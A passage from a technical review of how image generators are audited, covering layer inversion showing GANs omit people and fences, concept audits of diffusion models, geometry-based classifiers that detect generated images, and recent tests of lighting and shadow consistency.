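A missing person affects the Fréchet Inception Distance only by shifting the averages and covariances of the classifier's 2,048 features (*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, 2022). If people occupy a small patch of a few photographs, the shift is small, and a model that omits them but renders brickwork better can still get the better score.

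Borji also describes a test in which Ravuri and Vinyals trained an image classifier only on pictures from BigGAN-deep and then tested it on photographs. Its accuracy was 27.9% lower than that of a classifier trained on photographs. The test identified particular classes that BigGAN-deep had failed to capture, and FID did not predict the results.

### Left out or drawn badly?

Pixel counts can't show whether a church generator leaves people out or draws them so badly that the segmentation network doesn't recognise them. To find out, Bau and colleagues took photographs that contained the missing objects and looked for the closest picture the generator could make.

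Ordinary inversion searches for a latent code that reproduces a given image. On a 15-layer Progressive GAN, it failed even for images the generator had made itself, which means a perfect code exists. A poor copy of a photograph obtained this way would therefore not be evidence about what the generator can produce.

Their solution, layer inversion, reproduces the photograph with only the later layers, G_f, which turn a feature map r into a picture. Every picture that the whole generator can make is also one that G_f can make from some r. It follows that if G_f can't draw a fence, neither can the generator. The procedure has three steps:

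1. For each layer, train a small network to recover the layer's input from its output. Join these networks into one that estimates a code z₀ from a picture, and fine-tune it.
2. Run z₀ through the early layers, adding a small correction δᵢ at each one. Adjust the corrections to minimise

$$\ell\big(x, G_f(r)\big) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2$$

3. Let the later layers draw the picture from the resulting r, and compare it with the photograph x.

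The first term, ℓ, measures the pixel-level and perceptual differences between the two pictures. The second term keeps r close to feature maps that the early layers could produce. On 100 generated pictures, the method recovered the feature maps and the pixels with a correlation above 99%.

The generators' copies of photographs left out large human figures and the parallel bars of a fence, with no smears or distorted shapes in their place. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator skips these classes altogether. The bedroom generator also turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet, and the church generator sometimes kept the large shapes of a building but lost its architectural style.

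The argument from G_f to the whole generator is valid only if the search would have found a fence that G_f could draw. The 99% figure supports this only for generated pictures, which are the easy case. The network that supplies the starting point was also trained on generated pictures, which contain few large human figures. For a photograph of a crowd, the search may therefore start far from the right feature map, and the penalty on δ discourages large moves. Successful copies are also limited evidence, because G_f can draw some pictures that the whole generator can't. Still, the photographs and the pixel counts support the same conclusion, and the clean gaps would be hard to explain if the generator were drawing people badly.

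Omissions like these limit what a generator can compose. If no setting of its activations produces a fence, it can't put one around a church, either during training or when an experimenter edits the activations. But the omissions don't show that it fails to compose the classes it does generate.

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) carried out a similar audit without a fixed list of objects. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features, trained on DINOv2 activations, to compare 10,000 captioned photographs with pictures that four text-to-image diffusion models generated from the same captions. The models drew too few bird feeders, DVDs and blank white areas on documents, drew too many palm trees and wooden backgrounds, and did worst on rare concepts.

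Some gaps were specific to one model, such as the pans that Kandinsky left out and the other three included. Across all concepts, the deviations of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those of its successor 2.1, but only at 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Captions complicate the comparison, because a photograph may contain a bird feeder that its caption doesn't mention, and leaving it out is then hardly a fault in the model. The GAN audit doesn't have this problem, since an LSUN generator receives no text and is trained only to match the photographs.

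No comparable audit of GANs from 2025 and 2026 seems to exist. De Mitri and colleagues still list lack of diversity as a problem with GANs trained on small or unbalanced datasets.

### Classifiers that receive only geometry

A picture can contain all the right objects and still show an impossible scene. In a photograph, lines that are parallel in space, such as the top and bottom edges of a wall, point towards one spot, called their vanishing point. *ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) shows buildings generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6.1 with edges that should share a vanishing point but don't. These are selected examples, so they show that the error occurs but not how often.

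Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, looked for such errors on a large scale. They collected 400,000 photographs of rooms from LSUN and 125,000 street scenes, wrote captions for them automatically, and had text-to-image models draw pictures from the captions. They then trained three classifiers to tell generated pictures from photographs. None of the three received any pixels:

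- One received outlines of objects and their shadows, as found by a shadow detector.
- One received the straight line segments in the picture.
- One received a perspective field, which another network had estimated. It records, for every pixel, which way is up and how far the line of sight lies above or below the horizon.

Generated pictures also differ from photographs in colour and fine texture, which might affect the detectors that supply the outlines and lines. Sarkar and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels. It was 97.4% accurate on rooms, and they kept only the pictures on which it did no better than guessing. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier rates a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random photograph, so guessing gives 0.5.

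| Hard pictures | Pixel classifier | Best geometry classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 0.51 | 0.82 (lines) |
| Streets | 0.51 | 0.84 (perspective) |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.80 (perspective and shadows) |

The three geometry classifiers had AUCs from 0.72 to 0.97 across the test sets. They reached 0.82 even on pictures that the pixel classifier had got wrong every time. A geometry classifier that relied on the pixel classifier's cues would have scored below 0.5 on those pictures, so the three must use something else.

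Sarkar and colleagues used no GANs in their experiments, although their paper's introduction mentions StyleGAN. They trained their classifiers on images from Kandinsky 3, then tested them on images from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DeepFloyd, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly. Testing StyleGAN would be easy, because the training photographs included LSUN bedrooms.

### Different or impossible?

A classifier can separate two sets of pictures without finding an error in either. If a generator mostly shows rooms straight on at eye level, a perspective classifier could recognise its pictures even if every line were correct. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics, including the number and average length of line segments and the number of shadows, alone gave AUCs between 0.58 and 0.75. Part of the difference therefore lies in what the pictures show and how they frame it. The full classifiers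 did better, but that doesn't prove they detected bad geometry, since they could have learned subtler differences in content.

Sarkar and colleagues argue that it is, using maps of which parts of a picture most influenced each classifier. Many of the marked regions contain visible errors, such as two cars whose shadows fall in different directions. They describe others as "difficult to check but plausible". The maps are persuasive for single pictures, but nobody counted how many of the marked regions contained errors.

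The classifiers also worked on every new generator except DeepFloyd. A classifier trained on DeepFloyd could recognise DeepFloyd's images but did poorly on those from other generators. If all generators made the same perspective errors, the classifiers should have transferred in both directions, so at least some of what they detect is specific to particular generators.

### Lighting tests in 2026

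Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on generators from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work measures lighting directly, which avoids the problem of framing. *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022) made an early attempt at this with DALL-E 2. The lighting on the generated spheres was broadly consistent with that of real photographs, but deviated noticeably when a picture contained several spheres.

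In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) used photographs of 1,006 indoor scenes, each lit from up to 24 directions and containing a real grey sphere. They covered the sphere, asked 16 image generators to draw a matt grey one in its place, and estimated the light's direction from the drawn sphere's shading. The best models, FLUX.1 Fill and Z-Image Turbo, had median errors of 11.4 and 11.9 degrees, and the worst, Stable Diffusion 3.5, had a median error of 34.8 degrees. Errors were smallest when the light came from the front or above (about 12 degrees) and largest when it came from above and behind (42 degrees).

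Newer and larger models were no better. FLUX.1 Fill, from November 2024, beat every model released later, including Google's Nano Banana 2. Versions of FLUX.2 with 4, 9 and 32 billion parameters had errors of 16.7, 15.7 and 15.8 degrees. Sarkar and colleagues had speculated that better geometry would need changes to generator design and not just more data, and the lighting results are consistent with that.

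Giroux and colleagues also had the models draw two spheres in each picture, because a nearby lamp lights two places from different angles. For 12 of the 16 models, the median difference between the drawn angle and the true one was 5 degrees or less. They take this as a sign that the models track how light varies through a room. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in a median, so the errors in individual pictures may be much larger.

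Cast shadows give a similar result. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) removed an object's shadow from photographs and asked FLUX.1 Kontext to add one, without specifying the direction. Three human judges found the shadow on the correct side in 85.9% of scenes. The true direction was classed only as left, right or towards the viewer, so a shadow could count as correct and still be many degrees out.

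In both tests, a model adds one object to a real photograph, which already contains correct shading and shadows it can copy. Drawing a whole scene is harder because the model has to create the lighting and keep it consistent. Mirrors are difficult even in a real photograph. *Fill My Mirror* (2026) reports that generators often fill a mirror with a plausible reflection that faces the wrong way or puts objects in the wrong place.

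### Can the depth be right when the shadows are wrong?

The natural reading of these errors is that a generator draws locally plausible parts without a consistent scene behind them. Sarkar and colleagues note that accurate perspective and shadows require tight coordination of details across the whole picture. That reading seems to conflict with the depth maps that a fixed offset recovered from StyleGAN. (Anand Bhattad worked on both studies.)

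The two kinds of test conflict less than they seem to, because they require different precision. Suppose the top and bottom edges of a wall meet at a vanishing point. A shelf on that wall whose near end is 200 pixels to the left of that point and 50 pixels above it should slope down at 14 degrees. If the generator draws it at 11 degrees, its line, when extended, passes 11 pixels above the vanishing point. A line detector could register that error, but a depth map of the room would hardly change. The surface normals that Du and colleagues extracted from StyleGAN2's bedrooms differed from the reference normals by 13.9 degrees on average. Angles in a picture aren't the same as angles in space, but a readout with errors that large can't establish that the generator's geometry is precise enough for correct perspective.

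Scoring widens the gap because a depth score averages over all pixels, so one misplaced chair barely lowers it, whereas a single wrong shadow makes a scene impossible. If a model placed each shadow correctly 85.9% of the time, independently of the others, all five shadows in a room would be right in only 47% of pictures. Real errors are probably not independent, since a model that gets the lamp wrong may misplace every shadow consistently, and the scene would still be possible.

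Approximate depth and faulty shadows can therefore exist in the same model. The closest evidence for this comes from two versions of Stable Diffusion. Du and colleagues recovered surface normals from one, and the geometry classifiers could recognise images generated by the other, Stable Diffusion XL. For GANs, the evidence covers only depth, with results from StyleGAN, because the shadow and perspective results come from other kinds of generator.

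Besides imprecision, another possible cause is that the generator has good information about depth in its activations but doesn't use it when it renders shadows. An experimenter could distinguish between these causes in StyleGAN's bedrooms by extracting the normals of each wall, calculating where its edges should meet, and comparing that point with the edges in the image. If the edges are wrong in the way the extracted normals predict, the generator's representation of the scene is inaccurate, but if the normals are accurate and the edges are still wrong, the error arises during rendering.
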